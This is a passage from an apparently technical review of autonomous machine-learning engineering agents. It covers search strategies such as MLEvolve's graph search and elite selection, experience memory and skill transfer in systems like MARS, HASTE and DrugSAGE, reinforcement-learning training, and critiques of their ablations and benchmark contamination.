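After running a new candidate, MLEvolve gives it a reward of −1 if it crashed or produced no valid score, 1 if it worked but didn't beat the best score in its branch, and 2 if it did. AutoMLGen instead compared each candidate with its parent and added a bonus for fixing a bug, so a candidate could earn a reward for improving on a weak parent even when the branch already contained a better solution.

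MLEvolve passes the reward back along primary edges only. Suppose the word-count branch has five visits and a mean reward of 1.6, and the language-model branch has four visits and a mean of 1.0. The language-model branch is stuck, so the agent shows the backbone model the best word-count program as a reference. The new language model keeps punctuation, sets a new best for its branch and receives a reward of 2, which raises the branch's mean to 1.2. The word-count branch stays at five visits and a mean of 1.6, although the idea came from its best program. If the reward also travelled along the reference edge, the word-count branch's mean would rise to 1.67.

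*MLEvolve* justifies this by arguing that a reference is only auxiliary information, and Du and colleagues add that it keeps credit stable and easy to interpret. It also makes practical sense, because the agent shows the same few top candidates to many branches and the backbone model may ignore them. Crediting every reference would therefore reward candidates just for being shown. A branch that supplies good ideas also may not be the best one to keep working on. The drawback is that the agent never learns which branches are useful sources.

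A more serious weakness is that the reward, like ML-Master's, does not depend on the size of a gain, and it compares a candidate only with its own branch's record. A poor branch that improves a little at every step gets a 2 each time, while the leading branch gets 1s once it levels off. UCT, the selection formula that balances mean reward against visit counts, will tend to select the poor branch. This makes sense if the poor branch is about to overtake the leader, but the rewards don't indicate whether it is.

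Fang and Wang (2026), in *Exploit More, Explore Smarter for Budget-Constrained Agentic Search*, argue that closely bunched rewards do most harm when an agent can afford only tens or hundreds of trials, because the search then spreads over a wide, shallow tree. Their method, ExTS, rescales each score to a value r between 0 and 1 and then stretches the top of the range:

φ(r) = (e^(r/T) − 1) / (e^(1/T) − 1)

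At a temperature T of 0.5, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.79 and a score of 0.5 becomes 0.27, so the better candidate stands out more. On hard programming problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark, ExTS solved 19.1%, compared with 18.1% for standard MCTS. ExTS also changes when the tree may branch, so the reward formula may account for only part of this small gain. Fang and Wang tested prompts, programs, molecules and workflows, but no Kaggle tasks.

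### From UCT to elite selection

For the first half of its time, MLEvolve chooses every parent by UCT, walking down the primary edges from the root. Between 50% and 70% of the time limit, the probability of using UCT falls from 1 to 0.2. In the remaining cases the agent skips the walk and draws from an elite set, the three candidates with the best validation scores anywhere in the graph. The probability of drawing the candidate with rank r is

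P(r) = (1/r) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)

which is 55% for the best candidate, 27% for the second and 18% for the third. In the last 30% of the run, the best candidate therefore receives about 44% of all selections through this route alone. MLEvolve also lowers the exploration constant in UCT from 1.414 to 0.5 over the run, which makes the remaining UCT choices greedier.

Late in a run, MLEvolve behaves much like AIDE, which always improves the best program, but more than half the time it selects something else. The elite formula uses only the order of the scores, so if the best candidate has a loss of 0.20 and the next two have 0.40, their chances of being selected are the same as if the three were nearly tied.

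*MLEvolve* measures how widely the search spreads its effort with an effective number of branches, e^H, where

H = −Σ p × ln p

is the Shannon entropy and p is each branch's share of recent selections. If five branches each get a fifth of the selections, the effective number is 5. If one gets 65%, another 20% and three others 5% each, it is 2.9. In MLEvolve the number fell from 4.8 early in the search to 2.8 later on. In plain MCTS with a fixed exploration constant, it stayed near 4.3. The schedule therefore concentrates the search as its designers intended. Whether the concentration leads to better programs is a separate matter, which depends partly on how good the ranking is.

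The ranking is a weak point because each candidate computes its own validation score. One program may test itself on a fifth of the data and another on a tenth, or on an unusually easy split. Both elite selection and cross-branch reference compare these scores across the whole graph, so a candidate with an inflated score can attract much of the late search and influence other branches. In *Adaptive Proxy Evaluation for Autonomously Improving ML Agents*, Baskaran, Hebbar and colleagues consider such comparisons untrustworthy and add an outside evaluator to MLEvolve. It tests every candidate under identical conditions, with quick, rough tests at first and more thorough ones as the search narrows. Their agent reached a mean absolute error of 0.1354 on a ventilator pressure prediction task, better than any earlier method, though this was one run on one task.

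### How a loss function moved between branches

One of the real runs described in *MLEvolve* comes from a 2013 contest in which entrants predict which of 19 bird species are audible in a recording. Most species are absent from most recordings, so a model sees far more negative examples than positive ones and can learn mainly to predict absence.

One branch was stuck with a program that used focal loss, a training formula that multiplies each prediction's loss by the square of its error, so that nearly correct predictions count less. If the model gives a bird species a probability of 0.2, the weight is 0.04 when the species is absent (an error of 0.2) and 0.64 when it is present (an error of 0.8). Focal loss applies the same rule to both kinds of mistake, and the many small losses from absent species can still add up to more than the few large losses from species the model missed.

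The agent showed the backbone model strong programs from other branches. One of them used asymmetric loss, which has separate exponents for absent species (here 4) and present species (here 1). These exponents lower the weight for the absent species from 0.04 to 0.0016 and raise the weight for the missed bird from 0.64 to 0.8. The formula also ignores absent species with a predicted probability below 0.05. The backbone model replaced the loss function and the line that called it. It planned to keep the random seed, the five-part data split and the rest of the neural network unchanged, so any difference in score should come from the new loss.

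The example is good evidence that code can move between branches in this way. It only weakly supports the claim that the move helped, because it includes the backbone model's explanation of why the score should improve but not the resulting score.

In another example from the bird task, MLEvolve aggregated several branches after the whole search had stalled. Two branches supplied the new program's image-recognition network and its feature-pooling method, which suits short calls in a long recording. Another supplied a filter that keeps only frequencies between 500 and 8,000 hertz, to remove wind and traffic noise. The program also used focal loss, the formula that MLEvolve had replaced in the other example. Aggregation evidently depends on which programs the agent gives the backbone model and how the model interprets them, and it can carry over a part that another line of work has already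 abandoned.

In a task on detecting eye disease from retinal photographs, a branch's own history led to a different kind of change, with no input from other branches. After six steps, the branch had tried several ways to stop its model from overfitting, and none had raised the score. From the full sequence, the backbone model inferred that the network's design was limiting the score. The existing network divided each photograph into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which could blur tiny lesions. The backbone model added a second network that was better at picking up fine local detail and combined the two.

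### Two formal results

*MLEvolve* also proves two propositions about its search. One concerns how many pairs of branches the agent brings together. If a prompt includes candidates from q branches, it covers all q(q − 1)/2 pairs at once. If each prompt can include at most r branches, covering the same pairs takes at least

[q(q − 1)/2] / [r(r − 1)/2]

prompts, rounded up. With five branches there are ten pairs. A single aggregation covers them all, while prompts that each include two branches need ten expansions, and prompts with three need at least four.

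The proof is a counting argument, and "covering" a pair only means putting material from both branches into the same prompt. The backbone model may combine the two badly or ignore one of them. The proposition also doesn't account for the possibility that the model attends less to each program when a prompt contains five programs instead of two.

The other proposition shows that weighting by 1/rank concentrates selections on the top of the elite set. With three candidates, the average rank of the selected one is 1.64, compared with 2 if all three were equally likely. The agent needs four draws instead of eight to have a 95% chance of selecting the top-ranked candidate at least once. The proof assumes that the elite set stays fixed and that the draws are independent. The result holds for any ranking, so if the ranking is wrong, the agent returns to the wrong program more quickly. Neither proposition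 proves that MLEvolve finds better solutions than a tree search does.

### What the ablations show

The evidence on solution quality comes from ablations, in which the developers switch off one part of the agent and rerun it. *MLEvolve* reports one set on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite and another on nine competitions of mixed difficulty. Converted from percentages to numbers of competitions, the results for the search are:

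| Version | Competitions | Medals | Average share of human entrants beaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 22 | 18 | 88.4% |
| No graph search or selection schedule | 22 | 15 | 79.9% |
| Full agent | 9 | 6 | 82.4% |
| No own-branch history | 9 | 3 | 75.0% |
| No cross-branch reference | 9 | 5 | 75.9% |
| No elite selection | 9 | 5 | 71.4% |

On the Lite tasks, the agent won three fewer medals without its search design. This difference is probably more than chance, because the full agent's results vary little between runs. In the main experiment, its average over three runs and the standard error imply that it won 18, 18 and 17 medals on these tasks. But the reduced version lacked the reference edges, the falling exploration constant and elite selection all at once, so the difference measures only their combined effect.

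In the nine-task experiment, removing own-branch history reduced the medal count most, from six to three. Using this history doesn't require a graph, because any tree search can show the backbone model a candidate's ancestors, which lie on the path back to the root. Cross-branch reference does require links between branches. Removing it lowered the medal count by only one, but it also lowered the average share of human entrants beaten by 6.5 percentage points. That drop is more encouraging evidence for cross-branch reference, though with so few tasks, a large fall on one or two of them could produce the whole difference. The experiment didn't test the method without multi-branch aggregation.

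Neither set of ablations has error bars. Every medal rate corresponds to a whole number of competitions, which suggests that the developers ran each version once. If so, a difference of one medal could come from a single submission landing just above or below the bronze threshold.

Du and colleagues built their agent in steps and ran each version once on the 22 Lite tasks. Plain MCTS won nine medals. Adding a library of machine-learning advice raised the count to 11, adding own-branch history raised it to 13, and adding cross-branch reference and aggregation together raised it to 15. But the full agent's main results on the same tasks, a mean of 62.1% with a standard error of 3.0 points, imply three runs with 15, 13 and 13 medals. Two of these runs only matched the single run without links between branches, so the gain from the last step may be due to chance.

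The gain specific to the graph therefore looks small and uncertain. However, MLEvolve also has a memory that records results from the entire search and retrieves relevant ones before each plan, and this memory stayed active when the developers removed cross-branch reference. The experiment thus measures only what direct references add for an agent that already shares information through its memory. They might add more in an agent without one.

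*MLEvolve* also tracks progress over 12 hours on a set of representative tasks. By the end, the full agent beat 98.2% of human entrants, while plain MCTS beat about 70%. This gap of about 28 points is more than three times the 8.5-point gap on the Lite tasks. The choice of tasks may explain much of the difference, so the Lite result is the safer guide.

### PiEvolve and later designs

PiEvolve, an agent from the Indian company Fractal, also searches a graph. According to Fractal AI Research Labs' *PiEvolve*, the agent groups its candidates into chains of connected attempts and can merge ideas from different chains. Each chain has a priority score based on its quality and recent progress. The agent tries more new approaches while overall results are weak, then shifts to refining and debugging as strong chains emerge. It lowers the priority of chains that stagnate, or ends them. Fractal (2026)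 adds that priorities decay, which is meant to keep the search from settling on one solution too soon.

Counting recent progress is a sensible addition because it lets a chain that is still improving compete with one that is better but has levelled off. However, Fractal's description doesn't give the formula for the priority score and contains no ablations, so readers can't tell how much the graph contributes. *MLEvolve* reports a medal rate of 61.3% on the full benchmark for both its own agent and PiEvolve, using the same backbone model, Gemini 3 Pro, though PiEvolve had 24 hours per task and MLEvolve had 12.

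*HyperMCTS* (2026) proposes another structure for language-model agents in general. It adds a hypergraph, a graph in which one link can join any number of nodes, to the search tree. The links group outcomes from different branches by the kind of decision that led to them. In the spooky-author run, one group might contain every program that kept punctuation. The agent could then compare the results of that decision across the whole search, while a reference edge only shows it particular programs.

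Other recent agents keep the tree and share lessons instead of code. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (Jin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbor, in which each node holds a hypothesis, the code that tests it, the result and a short lesson. After each experiment, the agent rewrites the lessons of the node's ancestors, so that the nodes near the root summarise what whole lines of work have shown. A coordinator reads this tree and decides which branches to extend, drop or merge, while separate workers run the experiments. Arbor won medals on 19 of the 22 Lite tasks with GPT-5.5 as its backbone model. MARS keeps a common pool of lessons, and Chen and colleagues found that 63% of the lessons it used came from a different branch. This count depends on the backbone model citing the lessons it applies, so it shows that lessons often cross between branches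 but doesn't measure how much they improve the programs.

Sharing can also reduce variety. If every branch sees the same leading programs, the branches may become alike, and the search loses the benefit of keeping them separate. MLEvolve limits this by showing the backbone model programs from other branches only once a branch is stuck. In *ScienceFlow*, parallel workers explore independently and exchange only brief summaries of validated progress when they finish one stretch of work and choose the next. This restriction is meant to limit interference between workers.

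MLEvolver has no branches. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* describes how its backbone model reads summaries of its past attempts and can open any of them in full before it writes the next program. The model decides which attempts are relevant at each step, with no stagnation trigger. The size of the prompt limits how much it can read. In those experiments, the summaries and opened attempts had to fit within 32,000 tokens, along with the task description and the agent's other notes.

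## Experience memory within a run and across tasks

An agent can work for a day, but its backbone model retains nothing between calls. The model can use earlier attempts only if the scaffold puts them in the prompt, and a full record soon overflows the context window. In Chan and colleagues' 2024 experiments with AIDE, o1-preview generated about 200,000 tokens per competition, not counting the programs' terminal output.

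Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, tested a 30-billion-parameter model with increasing turn limits. They used ReAct, a simple scaffold that keeps the whole history of code and output in the prompt. When the history filled the context window, the scaffold deleted older messages that contained failed code. The medal rate rose until the limit reached 30 turns, then fell. In longer runs the agent often got stuck in repetitive loops, and the deletion rule probably made this worse because it removed the evidence of what had already failed.

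An agent's memory is the part of the scaffold that stores the results of past work and selects what the backbone model sees. AIDE has the simplest kind, a note on every earlier attempt, so the prompt grows with each program. *ScienceFlow* describes a way to limit this growth. After each result, the model writes a short "result card". When the cards outgrow their share of the prompt, the scaffold keeps the most recent and the best ones in full and replaces older ones with summaries. The originals stay in an archive, and the model can open any of them when it decides where to continue. No card is permanently lost, but the model has to recognise from a summary that the full card is worth opening.

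### MLEvolve's two stores

MLEvolve's Retrospective Memory consists of a fixed knowledge base and a record of attempts that grows during the run. The knowledge base lists suitable models for each type of task, such as classifying images or predicting a number from a table, with brief advice on using them. The developers compiled it from open-source code and competition websites. At the start of a run, the scaffold matches keywords in the task description to entries in the knowledge base and gives the matching entries to the backbone model as optional advice for its first drafts. *MLEvolve* justifies the knowledge base on the grounds that language models often make errors at the start of a specialised task because they know too little about it.

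The growing store, called the global memory, holds results from the current task. Each record contains the plan for a program, the outcome, an analysis and a feedback signal. The scaffold saves records automatically during the search, so MLEvolve doesn't need another language model to reflect on each attempt.

MLEvolve searches this store differently for planning and for debugging. To plan a change, the backbone model first writes a rough plan in prose, which the scaffold uses as a query to retrieve similar plans that succeeded or failed. The model then turns its rough plan into a detailed one that specifies which parts of the program to change. When a program crashes, the scaffold uses the error message as the query and retrieves similar errors that the agent has already fixed. For example, on the spooky-author task, a plan to add letter-sequence counts might bring up an earlier attempt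 with word pairs, while a GPU memory error might bring up the earlier fix of feeding the model fewer sentences at a time.

Each query goes through two searches. One looks for matching words, which works well for exact names such as XGBRegressor. The other compares meanings. A small neural network converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This search can match "boosted trees" with "XGBoost" even though they share no words. MLEvolve combines the two results by reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each record d the score

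score(d) = α / (k + r₁) + (1 − α) / (k + r₂)

where r₁ is the record's rank in the word search, r₂ is its rank in the meaning search, α sets the relative weight of the two, and k is a smoothing constant.

Suppose that k is 60 and both searches have equal weight (α = 0.5). A record that ranks third in both searches scores 0.5/63 + 0.5/63 = 0.01587. One that ranks first in one search and tenth in the other scores 0.5/61 + 0.5/70 = 0.01534, so the first record wins. Lowering k favours records that one search ranks at the very top over those that both rank fairly high. When k is 1, the scores are 0.250 and 0.295, so the second record wins. The two records tie when k is 2.6.

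Because the formula uses only ranks, the best available record gets a high score even if it isn't very relevant. MLEvolve therefore requires a similarity of at least 0.7 for retrieval. This threshold matters most early in a run, when the store contains few records and the closest match may have little to do with the query.

The ablations suggest that the memory helps. On the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions, removing both memory stores lowered the medal count from 18 to 15, as did removing the graph search. Gold medals fell from 12 to 11 without the stores and to 9 without the graph search. Removing the stores also lowered the average share of human entrants beaten from 88.4% to 81.9%. On nine competitions of mixed difficulty, the full agent won six medals, and removing either the knowledge base or the global memory reduced that to four. The share of entrants beaten fell from 82.4% to 76.1%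 without the knowledge base and to 73.6% without the global memory.

These counts are small and apparently come from one run of each version, so they don't show which store matters more. AutoMLGen also gained two medals on the Lite tasks when its developers added a library of machine-learning advice. The similar results make it more likely that such a library helps, although the same group built both agents and both libraries contain advice that people chose in advance.

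### Lessons from comparing programs

If a program switches to a new model, uses a different learning rate and beats its parent, the agent can't tell from the record which change to repeat. MARS tries to solve this by writing lessons. One language-model agent reads the execution log and extracts the findings. Another compares the program with the best earlier one and writes a lesson that names the change responsible, describes its effect and states a general rule for later attempts. When MARS fixes a crash, it writes a separate debugging lesson about the cause and how to avoid it.

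A reviewer, also a language model, discards lessons that repeat existing ones. The backbone model then sees the 30 most recent lessons and must cite any that it applies. Chen and colleagues found citations in 65.8% of solutions. In their Lite ablation, the medal rate fell sharply when they removed the memory, and fell less when they let the agent write lessons from each log alone, without the comparison. They observed that the agent then often drew overly broad conclusions from noisy logs.

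MARS compares each program with the best one so far, which may not be its parent. Programs from different branches may use different models, features and training schedules, so a gain can have many possible explanations. A parent and child usually differ in fewer ways. But comparing with the best program focuses the lesson on what the agent would have to do to improve its current answer.

A 24-hour MARS run cost $60.50, compared with $39.00 for AIRA-dojo, and Chen and colleagues attribute the higher cost to MARS's memory. MARS won medals in 43.1% of attempts, against 24.4% for AIRA-dojo with the same backbone model. The two agents also differ in how they search and write code, so the gap in medals doesn't show how much the memory helps.

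*Reasoning as Gradient* (2026) presents ROME, an agent whose memory is modeled on how neural networks learn. During training, the gradient shows how to adjust a network's numbers to reduce its error. Many training methods add momentum, a running average of recent gradients, so that one unusual batch of data doesn't change the direction too much. According to *MLEvolve*, ROME treats the model's reasoning about a result as a "gradient" that shows how to change the program, and stores successful sequences of changes as "momentum".

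This should help when progress comes from continuing in one direction, such as training ever larger versions of the same model. But the analogy is loose because, unlike a calculated gradient, a language model's explanation may be wrong and doesn't reliably indicate how large a change to make. Successful sequences also lack the warnings that MARS and MLEvolve get from their failures.

### Carrying knowledge to another task

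Most agents discard their memory when a competition ends. If an agent learns on the spooky-author task to try a pretrained language model early, it has to relearn this on the next text task. Several newer systems keep what they have learned.

ML-Master 2.0 uses hierarchical cognitive caching. A computer cache keeps the data in current use in a small, fast memory and leaves the rest in larger, slower storage. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) applies this idea to three kinds of information: experience from recent runs, knowledge refined from it, and "prior wisdom" that the agent can reuse. Chen and colleagues describe these as scripts, facts and strategies. For instance, the agent might start with the log of a program that counts letter sequences, reduce it to the fact that these counts lowered the loss by 0.04, and later keep only the strategy of trying letter sequences when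 a task involves writing style. Each step saves space and makes the information easier to apply elsewhere, but removes detail the agent would need to check it.

ML-Master 2.0 won medals in 127 of its 225 attempts on the full benchmark (56.4%), while the original ML-Master won 66. The newer agent also had a stronger backbone model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale instead of DeepSeek-R1, and 24 hours per competition instead of 12, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from caching.

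KAPSO, from the company Leeroo, instead uses a knowledge base about the domain to guide its search. It won medals in 50.7% of attempts with Gemini 3 Pro. Chen and colleagues measured 32.4% for AIDE and 37.8% for AIRA-dojo with the same model, but on their own hardware, so the comparison is rough. KAPSO's reported rates for valid submissions and for beating the median entrant are also exactly 50.7%. If these figures are accurate, nearly half of its attempts produced no valid submission, and every valid submission won a medal. No other agent in the comparison has this pattern, and it may result from how Leeroo recorded its results rather than from how KAPSO behaves.

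### HASTE's layered skills

HASTE, an agent from the University of Alberta, sorts its knowledge by how widely it applies. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) describes a store of 159 short text files, called skills. Five are global and apply to any machine-learning task. Another 46 apply to a single domain: 19 to tabular data, 15 to images and 12 to text. The remaining 108 each apply to a single competition, and HASTE loads them only when it attempts that competition again.

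For each new task, HASTE loads the global skills and those for the task's domain. It then proposes three very different approaches and tests each on one split of the data. It improves the best one for up to 20 rounds and the runner-up for up to six, undoing any change that lowers the validation score. It doesn't use a search tree. Kim and colleagues suggest that good advice narrows the options enough for a simple sequence of changes to work, but they haven't compared this approach with a tree search that uses the same skills.

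After a competition, HASTE's language model writes two to five lessons about what worked or failed. A coordinating agent compares them with the existing skills and decides whether to discard each lesson, keep it with its competition or rewrite it for wider use. It can rewrite at most half of the new lessons this way, and the rewritten versions can't name competitions or give exact scores. In one of the developers' examples, a note that the score on the cactus contest had reached 0.9997 becomes a general rule that further work brings little benefit when a score is already near its maximum. One text skill is to start with DeBERTa-v3-base, a pretrained language model. HASTE learned this in the insult-detection contest and applied it to Spooky Author Identification.

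HASTE also calculates some of its advice directly from the logs. If different model types got very different scores on a task, it records that the choice of model needs testing. It also counts how often each kind of adjustment improved the score, so later runs can try the most successful ones first.

Kim and colleagues report that HASTE won medals on nine of the 22 Lite competitions at first and on 17 after it had accumulated skills. However, they kept the nine medals and reran HASTE only on the 13 competitions it had failed, where it won eight more. Some of those eight would probably have come from a second attempt without any skills. If each such retry had a one-in-four chance of success, for example, HASTE would have gained about three medals. The experiment didn't include retries without skills as a control, so the increase from nine to 17 overstates the benefit of skills by an unknown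 amount.

HASTE already had between 5 and 59 accumulated skills when it made its "cold start" first attempts, according to Kim and colleagues' table. It won eight medals on the 11 competitions it first attempted with 21 skills or fewer, but only one on the 11 it first attempted with 29 or more. The later competitions may have been harder. Still, first attempts did not improve as skills accumulated, although they should have if the skills were as useful as the overall result implies.

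Other measures look more favourable. With skills, HASTE needed an average of 7.8 rounds to reach its best score, compared with 16.3 at the start. It kept 42% of its proposed changes when it had at most 15 skills and 85% when it had at least 50. Both measures depend on validation scores, and many of the later runs were retries, so they suggest that the search became more efficient but don't show that the final programs were better.

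In a separate test on eight competitions, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of using the same 159 skills:

| Skills in the prompt | Medals out of 8 | Mean test score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those for the task | 8 | 0.949 | 2.27 million |
| All 159 | 5 | 0.910 | 3.78 million |
| None | 5 | 0.893 | 1.86 million |

The result is tentative evidence that advice helps only if it's relevant. The selective version also loaded skills from earlier attempts at the same competition, so the experiment tests the value of old notes on a task as much as transfer from other tasks. With eight competitions and one run each, the three-medal gap could also be due to chance (Kim and colleagues report a p-value of 0.10).

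A more serious problem is that all eight scores of the selective version match those from the main experiment to three decimal places. Language-model agents hardly ever repeat results this exactly, which suggests that the same runs appear in both. HASTE won medals on all eight competitions in the main experiment. If Kim and colleagues reused those runs, the score of eight out of eight was certain in advance, while the other two versions had to win their medals in new runs. Five of the eight would then be first attempts that HASTE made with 21 skills or fewer. The table is therefore poor evidence that organising skills in layers makes an agent better.

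### A test on tasks the memory has not seen

A fairer test is to build the memory from one set of tasks, stop adding to it, and try it on others. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did this in *DRUGSAGE* for drug-property prediction, where a model estimates properties such as a molecule's solubility or toxicity. Their agent, DrugSAGE, built its memory from 16 small datasets and was then tested on 17 new ones.

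DrugSAGE stores how each type of model performed, which changes improved it and how the agent fixed errors. It can use this information to guide a tree search, which at first favors types of model that did well on past tasks, then gradually relies more on results from the new task. It can also skip the search and reuse the best program from a past task on the new data. It picks the task with the most similar description and dataset size from those of the same type that use the same metric.

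Zhang and colleagues rescaled the results so that the best method on each task scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Without any search, DrugSAGE averaged 0.90 on six of the new datasets and 0.97 on the other 11. It beat every other agent on both sets, even though the others could try up to 20 programs per task. When the researchers removed the most closely related past tasks from its memory, performance on three of the datasets fell by only 0.02 to 0.05 on each task's own metric.

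These results show that experience can transfer to new data, at least when the tasks are alike. The drug tasks all take a molecule and predict one property, whereas the data in MLE-bench ranges from bird recordings to ancient scrolls. An agent with 16 past Kaggle competitions in its memory would often find no close match for a new task.

### Experience in the model's weights

Developers can also store experience in the backbone model by training it on the work of agents. The lessons then take up no space in the prompt, and the model can use them in any scaffold. But developers can't read or delete individual lessons as they could in a text file, and they have to start again if they switch to a different backbone model.

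One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. This is slow for machine-learning engineering because every attempt involves training other models. To speed it up, Zhou and colleagues at Meta built SandMLE, which generates tiny artificial tasks. It starts from 60 MLE-bench tasks, none of them in the Lite set. Language-model agents take the structure of a task, move it to a new subject and invent a hidden rule that determines the correct answers. For example, a task about classifying animal photographs became one about road damage. This produced 848 training tasks, each with only 50 to 200 data samples. Programs took an average of 14 seconds to run, compared with 196 seconds on the original tasks.

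The reward for each attempt is the sum of several parts:

| Achievement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in the required format | up to 0.1 |
| Valid submission | 0.3 |
| Score above the median threshold | 0.1 |
| Score above the bronze threshold | 0.2 |
| Score above the silver threshold | 0.2 |
| Score above the gold threshold | 0.1 |

A correctly formatted attempt that reaches bronze but not silver therefore earns 0.7. A reward for gold medals alone would give a weak model almost nothing to learn from, since nearly all its attempts would get zero.

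The model makes several attempts at each task, and the training method scores each attempt by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four attempts earn 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.21, so the scores are −0.94, −0.94, 0.47 and 1.41. Training then makes the choices in the last two attempts more likely and those in the first two less likely. If all the attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that task.

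Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of the Qwen3 language model in the ReAct scaffold and tested them on the 22 Lite competitions. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate the work of a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the 60 original tasks. The table gives the number of medals.

| Model size (parameters) | Scaffold | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
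| 8 billion | ReAct | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 14 billion | ReAct | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 30 billion | ReAct | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 14 billion | AIDE | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 30 billion | AIDE | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 14 billion | AIRA-dojo | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 billion | AIRA-dojo | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Most of the gains are only one or two medals, which would mean little on their own. Together they are more convincing, because reinforcement learning never lowered the medal count and raised the total from 25 to 37. Much of the benefit carried over to scaffolds the model hadn't trained in, though the larger model won no more medals with AIDE.

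Imitation training didn't raise the total, and it sometimes did harm. On MLE-Dojo, another collection of Kaggle tasks, the untrained 30-billion-parameter model produced valid submissions on 71.0% of tasks in an unfamiliar scaffold. The version trained by imitation did so on 17.7%, and the version trained by reinforcement learning on 83.9%. The imitation-trained model had apparently learned habits specific to one scaffold instead of general engineering skills.

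Imitation can still work with more data. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes Agents-A1, a 35-billion-parameter model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Part of its training data consists of search trees that stronger models produced while working on tasks from MLE-Dojo and past Kaggle competitions. These models used a scaffold similar to MLEvolve's, where each node is a program that the agent can run, edit or reject. The developers kept runs that ended with valid and competitive submissions and cut sections where the agent was getting worse. They preserved the links between programs so the model could learn when to continue with a program and when to return to an earlier one.

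Agents-A1 was trained on about 100,000 records of work in several fields, including web research and science. On MLE-bench Lite, the original model won medals in 16 of 66 attempts, three per competition. After imitation training, it won 26. In a final stage, specialist models scored Agents-A1's own attempts word by word, and the count rose to 29. Because the training data covered many subjects, the search trees may not account for all ten medals gained from imitation.

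The scaffold also gives Agents-A1 a notebook for recording decisions, hypotheses and failed strategies. When the history becomes too long, the scaffold summarises it but leaves the notebook intact. Training can teach the model how to conduct a search, but the weights don't store what happened earlier in the current one.

### Wrong lessons and misleading matches

A false lesson can do more damage than a forgotten one. In the invented spooky-author run, the first language model ran out of GPU memory and crashed. The agent might conclude that pretrained language models are too large for this machine, when it only needed to feed the model fewer sentences at a time. If the agent follows that lesson in later plans, it will never run the experiment that would disprove it.

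Chen and colleagues checked how often MARS makes such mistakes. They asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to examine 3,611 lessons about solutions, and it judged that 88.3% correctly identified the cause of the change in score. At that rate, about 420 of the lessons are wrong, and a prompt with 30 lessons would contain three or four wrong ones on average. The researchers also read 20 lessons and judged 18 to be correct, but that sample is too small to confirm the figure, since it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 68% to 99%. A firmer test would be to undo the change named in the lesson and rerun the program with everything else the same.

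MARS limits the damage from false lessons by showing only the 30 most recent lessons, but useful ones eventually disappear too. HASTE keeps its skills indefinitely, so a mistake can affect many later competitions. When a new lesson contradicts an existing skill, HASTE keeps both and adds the conditions under which each applies. For example, one skill is to combine models if their predictions are not too strongly correlated, with the caveat that a weak model can drag down a strong one. This only works if HASTE detects the contradiction, and Kim and colleagues haven't measured how often it does or how often it promotes a lesson that should have stayed with one competition.

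Even a correct lesson can mislead if the agent applies it to the wrong task. HASTE learned from a contest on predicting taxi fares that taking the logarithm of the target can increase the error, and it stored this as a skill for all tabular data. But taking the logarithm usually helps in a contest that measures errors on a logarithmic scale. Both contests involve predicting a number from a table, so sorting skills by type of data can't separate them. The agent would also have to compare the metrics, as DrugSAGE does.

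Error messages cause similar confusion. A program can run out of GPU memory because it processes too much data at once or because an earlier program is still occupying the GPU. The messages may be nearly identical, so a search by similarity can return the wrong repair. This usually does little harm, since the agent quickly finds that the program still crashes. A poor choice of model does more harm. On a task about toxic comments in the HASTE test with all 159 skills in the prompt, the agent repeatedly tried a large version of DeBERTa that exceeded the available memory. It scored 0.981, while the agent without any skills used simpler models and scored 0.985.

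DrugSAGE had a comparable failure on a dataset of lethal doses. The program it reused from the most similar past task had an average error of 0.547, and a new search guided by the same memory reduced this to 0.502. On solubility, the reused program did better, with an error of 0.686 compared with 0.722 after the search. Task similarity is therefore a reasonable way to choose a starting point, but the agent needs to test what it retrieves against at least one alternative.

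### Skill or advance notice

Kaggle competitors also bring experience from earlier contests, and nobody considers this cheating. An agent can likewise learn a general skill, such as testing several types of model before choosing one, but if its notes record which model won a particular contest, it has been given the answer to that contest in advance. Much of what agents store falls between these two cases. "Use this pretrained model for small sets of plant photographs" is general advice, but if only one contest in the benchmark has such a set, the advice works as a hint about that contest.

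Stored advice can still be specific to a competition after its name is removed. When HASTE retried the competitions it had failed, Kim and colleagues withheld the skills specific to each competition so that they could measure transfer. But HASTE had already had the chance to rewrite lessons from the failed attempts as domain skills, which the retries loaded. MLEvolve's knowledge base may have a similar problem because its developers drew on competition websites, which also host discussions of winning solutions. MLE-bench forbids agents to look up other people's solutions during a run, but a developer can include the main ideas in a knowledge base beforehand. Removing MLEvolve's knowledge base reduced its medals from six to four, but this result doesn't show whether the advice was general or happened to suit the nine competitions tested.

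Training data creates the same difficulty and is harder to inspect. Zhou and colleagues kept the Lite competitions out of their set of 60 original tasks. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* describes the past Kaggle competitions in its training data but does not state whether they include any of the 22 in the test. Every backbone model may also have memorised public solutions before anyone builds an agent around it.

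A developer could separate an agent's skill from prior knowledge of the test competitions by building its memory only from competitions that ended before a certain date, freezing it, and testing the agent on later ones. A version with an empty memory would get the same number of attempts for comparison. DrugSAGE's division into 16 old and 17 new datasets comes closest to this design. Knowledge of past problems is useful to an agent that will handle a steady stream of similar ones, and a test on similar new tasks measures that advantage fairly. A test of how an agent copes with an unfamiliar problem should use a memory that contains nothing from the competitions in the test.

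## Writing, editing and repairing the code

The search policy and the memory determine which program an agent works on and what the backbone model sees. The model must then turn an idea into code that runs and tests the idea fairly.

### One improvement, written two ways

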